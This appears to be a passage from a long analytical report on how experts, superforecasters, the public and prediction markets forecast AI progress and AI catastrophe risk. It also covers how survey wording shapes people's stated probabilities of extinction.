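Superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. Four months of debate in the XPT had barely changed the superforecasters' estimates, so the nine months of AI progress between the surveys may have persuaded them more than the arguments did. The public's estimates hardly changed and fell further behind those of both groups.

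On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. In the XPT, their median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. In the 2026 survey, their median for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts' 2050. The definitions and the people differ between the two, so the dates aren't comparable, but the order has reversed. The experts were very uncertain, giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it comes before 2100.

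The groups differed more on when AI would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. An official who assumed from the XPT that superforecasters always expect slower AI progress than experts would therefore adjust the superforecasters' forecasts in the wrong direction.

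### Benchmarks that AI passed years early

LEAP's clearest miss so far is on FrontierMath, a set of math problems. The hardest ones in LEAP's question might take a doctoral student several days to solve. When the first survey ran, the best AI score was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and thought he was more optimistic than most.

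The experts' forecast for 2030 was thus at least 19 points too low, and the public's at least 44. Giving the public a quarter of the weight would have lowered the combined forecast to about 69%, further from the outcome. As with the forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, both groups erred in the same direction and the less expert group erred by more, so giving the public any weight would have made the combined forecast worse.

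23% of the experts and 6% of the public did expect scores of at least 90% by the end of 2030, but this minority is almost invisible in a median. To benefit from its views, the official would have needed a way to identify its members beforehand, for example from their record on earlier questions.

Experts made a similar error about programming. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the results came out. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would mean eight correct answers on a set of that size. A few more correct answers can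 raise the score a lot when the set is this small, but the median expert had expected reaching 33% to take five years.

Todd attributes his mistakes to two causes. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in scores from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when on a steady trend it can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Other people looking at the same charts could have made the same mistakes, and averaging their forecasts would not remove them.

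In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thinks forecasters would have done well to assume that anything the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. These leaders have a commercial interest in optimism, and some LEAP experts gave good reasons for discounting their forecasts. One recalled that Elon Musk had been wrong about self-driving cars for years. If Todd is right, though, the experts who built the systems had useful information that other experts and the public discounted.

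Scoring forecasts early can overstate how much people underestimate AI progress. A forecast that AI will take until 2030 to reach 75% can be proved wrong in 2026 if AI gets there by then, but a forecast that self-driving cars will take over by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030 ends. The misses known so far therefore come disproportionately from questions on which AI beat expectations.

Questions whose dates have already passed avoid this problem. They include the XPT's benchmark questions, on which forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. On another, from LEAP, Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had shown its participants a historical baseline of 2% for work hours, which the economists who produced it have since revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%. An inaccurate baseline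 can mislead both experts and the public, so part of the error may not reflect their views on AI.

### The Millennium Prize problems

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Before AI's successes, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

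LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts in August and September 2025 on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public largely agreed with them. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Sceptics replied that a Millennium problem can take a mathematician's whole career, far longer than the afternoon gifted teenagers need for Olympiad problems.

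AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that a computer checked every step of that proof. The median forecaster in every group had given such a result a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, more than a year later.

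The forecasters may nevertheless get good scores, because LEAP's question resolves only when the Clay Institute recognises a solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this rule and put the 2027 probability at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

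The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", since no AI solution was published by the end of 2025. If it does, a 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, and Mayland's 2% will score 0.0004. For 2030, the panel's 20% will score 0.64 if the Clay Institute has recognised one of the proofs by then and 0.04 if it hasn't. Recognition of the Poincaré proof took seven years, so the scores will depend partly on how quickly a committee works. They will also depend on how well forecasters know the rules and understand AI.

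It also means the panel's members may have answered different questions. Many who gave low numbers cited the two-year rule, while others seem to have thought only about the mathematics. Mayland warns that with a poorly defined question, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The median of such answers is hard to interpret, even if many people contribute.

The three groups gave similar forecasts, so adding the public's to the experts' would have made little difference. The public's forecasts might have improved those of another group of experts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. The LEAP public was closer to the truth, giving roughly the same 60% chance by 2040 as the LEAP experts. But LEAP's respondents answered eight or nine months later, after AI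 had won Olympiad gold, so the extra news may explain their advantage.

Metaculus users were perhaps a little more optimistic. On *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 people gave a combined forecast of 58%. On *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 225 people gave 40%. Multiplying the two gives a 23% chance of an AI solution before 2028, about twice the LEAP figure. The forecasts probably imply a lower chance than that, because AI was more likely to be the solver if the solution came later. A stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035, but only 17 people had answered it.

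### A crowd that did well on benchmarks

A group of 421 people accurately forecast, a year ahead, how AI would score on benchmarks at the end of 2025. They were answering a survey by the website AI Digest, which recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the survey.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
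|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters predicted scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath almost exactly, overestimated SWE-bench, and underestimated the other two benchmarks. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%. Only some of the forecasters had seen these results, which gave them some help.

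This crowd was also unusual in that about 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were mostly junior specialists with strong views about AI, so their success supports consulting more people who follow the field closely, but gives little support for consulting people who don't.

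A large platform crowd did much worse on an older set of forecasts. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. It later scored the 69 that had resolved by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Despite prize money, the crowd did only slightly better than a baseline that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site.

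Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and accuracy did not depend on the number. If forecasters' errors are correlated, these groups may have been large enough that adding more people would not help. An earlier, smaller Metaculus series, answered by leading forecasters and AI safety experts together, had an average score of 1.77. Its questions were different, so this is only weak evidence that a carefully chosen mix of people can forecast better than an open crowd.

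The Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI research papers. Across all questions, its errors showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. Some of these measures had little to do with AI. One was the power of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT came out.

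### Money, jobs and everyday use

Forecasts of AI's economic effects may be an exception to the pattern of forecasts being too slow. Todd notes that he and most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Someone who had raised every forecast because of AI's benchmark results would have overestimated its effect on jobs.

Public concern also grew more slowly than the Epoch survey's respondents expected. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch thinks people close to AI may have overestimated how much everyone else would notice it. The survey didn't include the general public, who might have predicted this better because the question was about their own concerns.

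Revenue is the main economic measure that people greatly underestimated. The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch calculates that even if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July.

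Even forecasters who expected very fast AI progress sometimes overestimated its speed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI causing a sudden surge in AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review by the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, found that OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction but its market value fell short of it. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

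Many of LEAP's questions about adoption have not resolved yet, and the order of the groups' forecasts varies by question. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
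| Capacity of the world's largest data centres, 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year when three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

Self-driving cars may be the best test of whether outsiders can correct experts' optimism. Mayland forecast that self-driving cars would make 2.2% of trips in 2027, while the median expert forecast 7.3%. He expected companies to face new rules and physical obstacles in each city, however good the technology became. If he is right, superforecasters will have improved a forecast about AI in the same way they would have improved the XPT's hydrogen forecasts.

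The public sometimes expects faster early adoption than experts do. It forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up 2.5% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027 and 15% in 2040, while experts forecast 1.6% and 25%. The public seems to expect a steadier rise. If adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, adding the public's view would make the forecast too high at first and too low later.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

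In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of the major risks by 2100. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that people who underestimated AI's abilities must also have underestimated its dangers. But this measure of accuracy includes questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen, so it may hide a relationship between skill at forecasting AI and views on AI risk.

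In the Epoch survey also, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One year of benchmark scores did not show whose longer-term view was right.

Forecasters can also be wrong about AI's abilities without having much reason to change their view of the risk. When superforecasters in the XPT assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk moved only about a quarter of the way to the experts'. The rest of the gap depends on what each group thinks AGI would do.

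Experts' median forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If both numbers are right, moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises the estimated risk by 0.8 percentage points. This arithmetic is approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly, and it relies on experts' judgment of how dangerous rapid progress would be, which no benchmark has tested.

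The scored questions closest to AI risk concern abilities that could help someone cause a disaster. In the Epoch survey, people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous abilities by the end of 2025. They gave a 60% chance for computer security, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

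The forecasters' largest error was about biology. Many doubted that AI could meaningfully help people without much expertise create biological threats, and Epoch judges that GPT-5.2 can. Epoch adds that, in a 2025 study, superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much AI would help. The Forecasting Research Institute published a study of this subject, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in July 2025. If specialists and generalists share an error, combining their forecasts won't remove it.

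AI that gives more help with biology makes a biological attack more feasible, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether anyone tries to carry one out and how well safeguards and public health systems work. Forecasters could underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate the danger if they also underestimate those defences.

One of the XPT questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute also plans to check whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years differ from everyone else in their views on extinction.

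## Surveys asking the public how likely AI catastrophe is

During the XPT in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the survey with the institute, says they came largely from the UK and the US. Asked for percentages, they gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris as *#200* (2024), Karger recalled first wondering whether the institute could have "just asked random people on the internet" instead.

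The institute then asked people from the same sample to estimate the risks again by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, a 600,000-fold drop in the AI estimate. (Some later accounts swap the two medians.)

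### The format and the examples

The institute changed both the answer format and the examples beside it, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The format alone could have lowered the answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting risks, reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". Someone who wants to express slight worry would therefore pick a lower probability when answering in odds. But it is hard to believe that this explains a 600,000-fold drop.

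The examples probably mattered too, since people may have taken them as a hint about which answers were reasonable. In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and Karger says several people chose the lowest number left. They may have been very badly calibrated, or they may only have meant that the risk was tiny. To separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without examples.

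People can use percentages just as loosely to mean "unlikely". According to Karger, when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and then put it at about 15%.

Neither of the graduates' answers is a good forecast. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts agreed on roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids. Extinction from any cause must be at least that likely, but the graduates' answer of 1 in 15 million is 600 times lower. If the XPT's participants were roughly right about natural causes, the second method produced answers that were far too low, though that doesn't make the 5% right.

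However, AI's share of the estimated risk hardly changed between the two formats. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. A ratio of medians from separate questions may not match the share a typical respondent would give AI, but people may have had a steadier idea of how AI compares with other threats than of how large any threat is.

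If the official averaged the AI experts' 3% with the graduates' forecast, they would get 2.5% using the first survey and 1.5% using the second. The size of the adjustment to the experts' estimate would depend mostly on how the institute had asked the question.

### Other dates, scales and threats

Even surveys that ask for percentages can disagree widely. In June 2023, Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked 2,407 American adults for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They weighted the answers to represent the US population and got a median of 15%, more than seven times the graduates' 2%. The typical answer also depends on the measure used, since the mean was 26% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of people would have said exactly zero.

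Several differences between the surveys could explain the gap between 2% and 15%. The earlier survey covered only graduates, took place before ChatGPT came out, and included other threats to humanity. In the later one, Elsey and Moss also asked people about a statement, signed by prominent figures in AI, that called the risk of extinction a global priority. Reading it may have raised some estimates. The XPT experts' 3% lies between the two public medians, so one survey would lead the official to lower the experts' figure and the other to raise it.

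People's answers also depend on the time frame. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults, using verbal answers instead of percentages. It estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Shortly before, YouGov had asked a similar question with no time limit, and 44% said extinction from AI was somewhat or very likely. The lack of a time limit may explain much of the difference, although people may also agree more readily to "somewhat likely" than to "moderately likely".

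The April and June results are less contradictory than they look. If the risk were the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 would mean about a 2% chance in the first 10 years. Many people would call 2% "not at all likely", the most common answer in April.

Older surveys show how much people's estimates depend on the lowest answer available. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 study of 395 Americans, describes a 2013 survey in which people chose from a list of probabilities. The lowest was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". In that survey, 24% of people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. Only 13% did so in the 2018 study, where people typed a percentage into an empty box.

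Asking people to type a percentage into an empty box also causes errors, because they rarely use decimals. For the same 100-year period, 20% of the 2018 participants entered 0 and 12% entered 1, but only 4% entered anything in between. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would probably have typed 0 or 1, and 1% is 10,000 times too high.

Researchers can instead offer a list of options that includes very small probabilities, but this can make the median unstable. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg gave people 18 options, six of them below 1%, for the chance of extinction within 50 years. Two samples of more than 200 people, asked identically worded questions, had medians of 1% and 0.00001%. This can happen when answers split into two groups. If 51% of a sample choose 1% or more and the rest choose a tiny probability, the median is at least 1%, but it becomes tiny if a few people switch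 groups.

In the 2018 study, asking whether humans would "go extinct" or "be wiped out" made no difference to the answers. Participants' estimates were also fairly consistent across time periods. The medians were 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years, and a steady 5% per century would give about 23% over 500 years. But each participant answered for all the periods, so they could have adjusted one answer to fit another.

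Respondents were also surprisingly confident in their 50-year estimates, with a median confidence of 80 out of 100, though 49 people volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

How worried people seem about AI also depends on what other threats the survey lists. When Rethink Priorities asked in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, fewer than chose any of the other four specific threats. In Britain, YouGov let people pick up to three causes from a list in 2023, and about 17% included AI. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to name three causes without a list, 9% mentioned AI. The share naming climate change was higher without the list (58%) than with it (38%).

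Some people who chose AI from the list may not have thought of it as a threat until they saw it there. Others may have thought of it but worried about looking silly. Either way, a question about AI alone will make the danger seem more prominent in people's minds than it usually is.

### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Two more recent national polls collected answers in words instead of numbers, so their results don't convert into probabilities. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is 9 points above YouGov's 2023 figure. If the wording was close enough to compare, more people now take the danger seriously.

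The polling company Public First surveyed Americans for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, says that 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. That same week, two Anthropic employees publicly put the chance at 10% within ten years. Someone who believed that estimate could reasonably have called the risk large, moderate or small.

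The poll's timing makes it hard to use as independent evidence. Respondents who had just heard the 10% figure may have been repeating it, and answers that only repeat the experts' forecast add no information to it.

Politics seems to influence the answers too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. AI's progress was the same for both groups, so they must have heard different things about it or interpreted the same news differently.

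### Framing effects among AI researchers

Experts' answers also depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The dates collected are now old, but the survey is still useful here because it gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question.

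Half the researchers estimated the chance that AI would reach a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The results differed even though both versions ask for points on the same curve. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first version and 17 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues didn't know which was more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

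The same survey produced the 69-year gap, described earlier, between machines outperforming people at every task and the automation of every occupation. Wording may not be the only cause. Before the question about all occupations, the researchers surveyed had considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases could have made full automation seem further off.

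Grace and colleagues also gave each researcher one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question describes one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so its probability should be no higher than the first question's, but the median answer was twice as high. The medians may exaggerate the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10. But a gap as large as the one between the means would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. People seem to have given the last question a higher probability because it named a specific danger, which made the danger easier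 to imagine.

A factor of two is tiny compared with the graduates' factor of 600,000, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Grace and colleagues did not ask the researchers for odds alongside examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues suspect that researchers' quantitative training would partly protect them. They also found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and infer that examples would be unlikely to make those people's answers collapse. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are not a substitute for running the experiment. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, as of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried it on superforecasters or domain experts either. It might lower the two groups' estimates by different factors, which would change the eightfold gap between them.

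The institute had by then begun a larger experiment on small probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. Participants estimate probabilities with known answers, such as an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and the researchers compare how accurate the estimates are under different ways of asking. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some methods were doing better than others, though Karger did not yet know whether this would last. Such a test can find the format in which people best express small probabilities, but it can't show that they know anything about AI, because there are no records of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

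### An audience at Harvard

One of the researchers' extinction questions was asked again at a public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

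The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The next range above 40–60% was 60–80%, so the smallest possible rise in the median was 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The experts may have already taken the arguments into account, but two people are very little evidence.

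The audience's starting point of 50% was ten times the AI researchers' median for the question that Kestin and Soares adapted. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which rules out some of the ways governments might prevent a disaster. Their lowest answer range covered everything under 5%, so someone who put the risk at 4% and someone who put it at 1 in 30 million would have chosen the same answer. People who choose to attend an event about a book with that title are also probably more worried about AI than most.

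Even with a self-selected audience, the study can show that an hour of argument changes some people's stated probabilities, at least for that evening. Without a comparison group, it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to agree with the speaker. The study also can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate. If the official pooled them, the 29 increases would not count as 29 independent reasons for concern, because all of those people had just heard the same talk.

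### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Sampling error, the error that comes from asking some people instead of everyone, shrinks as a survey grows. The researchers' answers to the question about AI advances had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With 1,321 answers, the standard error of the mean is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points. Four times as many answers would have cut it to about 0.3.

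Asking about loss of control instead of AI advances raised the mean by 3.2 points, five times the standard error. Error caused by a question's wording affects everyone who answers it, so recruiting more people doesn't reduce it. If the institute had surveyed a million graduates, its median for each format would have been very precise, but the two medians would still have differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

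Greenberg's medians varied partly because a few respondents could shift them, so a larger sample would have helped. It would have measured more precisely how Americans answer that question with those 18 options, which is different from estimating the probability of extinction.

Asking the question in several formats and averaging the answers, as Grace and colleagues did with their dates, helps if the formats err in opposite directions. But the result also depends on the averaging method. The graduates' AI estimates were 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another. The ordinary average is 1%, while averaging the logarithms gives about 1 in 39,000. An official would have to choose between these averages with no outcomes to check them against.

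### What the surveys can measure

Surveys are better suited to finding out what people want done. Support for a pause in developing more advanced AI has been fairly steady across polls. In early 2023, YouGov asked the question three ways and found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities added a brief opposing view and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Sputnik reports that Public First's September 2026 poll found 48% in favour and 31% against. These differences matter in politics, but they are much smaller than the differences between surveys that ask for probabilities.

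In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not stop.

Answers to questions about attitudes can also depend on how the questions are asked. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities found 48% a few months later. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities offered more answers between the extremes.

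"Concern" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that people may say they are concerned because they think a disaster is likely, because it would be terrible, or because it makes them anxious. When the group asked American adults how much they worried in daily life about AI's effects, 72% said only a little or not at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, and jobs and children the most effective.

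How much people want done about extinction risk is only weakly related to how likely they think extinction is. Participants in the 2018 survey gave a median rating of 6.2 out of 10 for the priority the government should give to preventing human extinction, and 2.5 for the priority they thought it gave. But the correlation between participants' risk estimates and the priority they wanted was below 0.2, so the estimates accounted for less than 4% of the variation. Many of those who wanted more done put the chance of extinction within 50 years at 1% or less.

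## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms on distant AI questions

People who know little about a question have a reason to stay out of a prediction market, where they could lose money, but they risk nothing by giving a careless answer to a survey. Markets might therefore get better forecasts from a crowd than surveys do, at least on questions that resolve soon enough for the winners to collect.

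### How a price combines opinions

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If "yes" costs 30 cents, "no" costs 70 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to make 10 cents on each "yes" contract, and their buying pushes the price up.

Traders who bet more move a prediction market's price further. Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that if traders have logarithmic utility, meaning an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are, the price equals the average of their beliefs weighted by their budgets. Suppose 99 traders with $100 each think an event has a 10% chance, and one trader with $10,000 thinks it has a 40% chance. The plain average of their beliefs is 10.3%, but the price would be about 25 cents.

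Giving rich traders more influence over the price improves the forecast if they got rich by forecasting well. According to economists' marginal trader hypothesis, enough informed traders can keep the price accurate even when most people in the market are biased. But rich traders can also be biased or dishonest. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined two years of trades on the 2012 US presidential election at Intrade, an early prediction market. They found widespread wishful thinking, and a well-funded trader whose long attempt to manipulate the price had modest success.

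A price can also differ from the average belief when no trader is biased. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, start from a model in which traders have equal budgets, don't mind risk and bet everything they have. If their beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, the average belief is 10%, but the price is 16.7 cents. At that price, only a sixth of the traders buy "yes", but "yes" contracts cost so little that these traders can afford as many as the others buy of "no". In this model, the price of an unlikely event is too high even if traders don't have to wait for their money.

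### Markets against polls

Much of the reputation of prediction markets comes from elections. Maresca cites a comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the result than 74% of 964 opinion polls from five US presidential elections. But opinion polls measure how people would vote today, and aren't forecasts. A fairer test has some people trade and others state probabilities for the same events.

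Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared prediction markets with polls during the Good Judgment Project in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll on 261 world events. The market price was more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10% to 20% and added that traders often misjudge when to bet heavily. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions, when the outcome was furthest away.

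That experiment left out superforecasters. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) included them in a comparison on 136 later questions. The table shows Brier scores on the original 0-to-2 scale.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Pooled team forecasts | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Groups of superforecasters were about 21% more accurate than ordinary groups three times their size. The difference between markets and polls was small enough to be due to chance. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' probabilities scored 15% better than the most elaborate pool of ordinary forecasters. Some superforecasters had chosen which method to use, so the comparison in the right-hand column is not fully random.

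In both experiments the traders and the poll forecasters were different people. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed that difference by making 535 traders state a probability each time they placed an order. On 113 questions, the market price scored 0.227 and the plain average of the traders' stated beliefs scored 0.283 (lower is better). Keeping only the most recent fifth of the beliefs improved their score to 0.249, weighting people by their records improved it to 0.217, and extremising improved it to 0.210. The final gap between beliefs and prices could be due to chance. But the average of the two also scored 0.210, and its advantage over the price alone was statistically significant, so the traders had information that the price did not reflect.

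Much of a market's advantage over a plain average therefore seems to come from giving more weight to recent opinions and skilled forecasters, which an organiser can also do without a market. An official who wants a crowd's view of AI would probably gain more from choosing the crowd carefully than from having it trade. But these experiments used play money and questions that typically stayed open for about three months, and none compared the crowd with AI researchers.

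An obscure AI question may attract few traders, which makes the market's design matter more. In another experiment, Atanasov and colleagues compared a market in which people had to find someone to trade with to one in which a computer program always offered a price. The second market was more accurate, particularly on questions with little trading.

### Waiting ten years for a dollar

On distant questions, a trader also has to consider what else the money could earn. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within ten years, safe bonds pay 4% a year, and the market pays no interest on stakes. If "yes" costs 20 cents, it looks far too expensive, and a trader who knows the true chance can buy "no" for 80 cents. The expected payout is 99 cents after ten years, a return of about 2.2% a year, which is less than the bonds pay.

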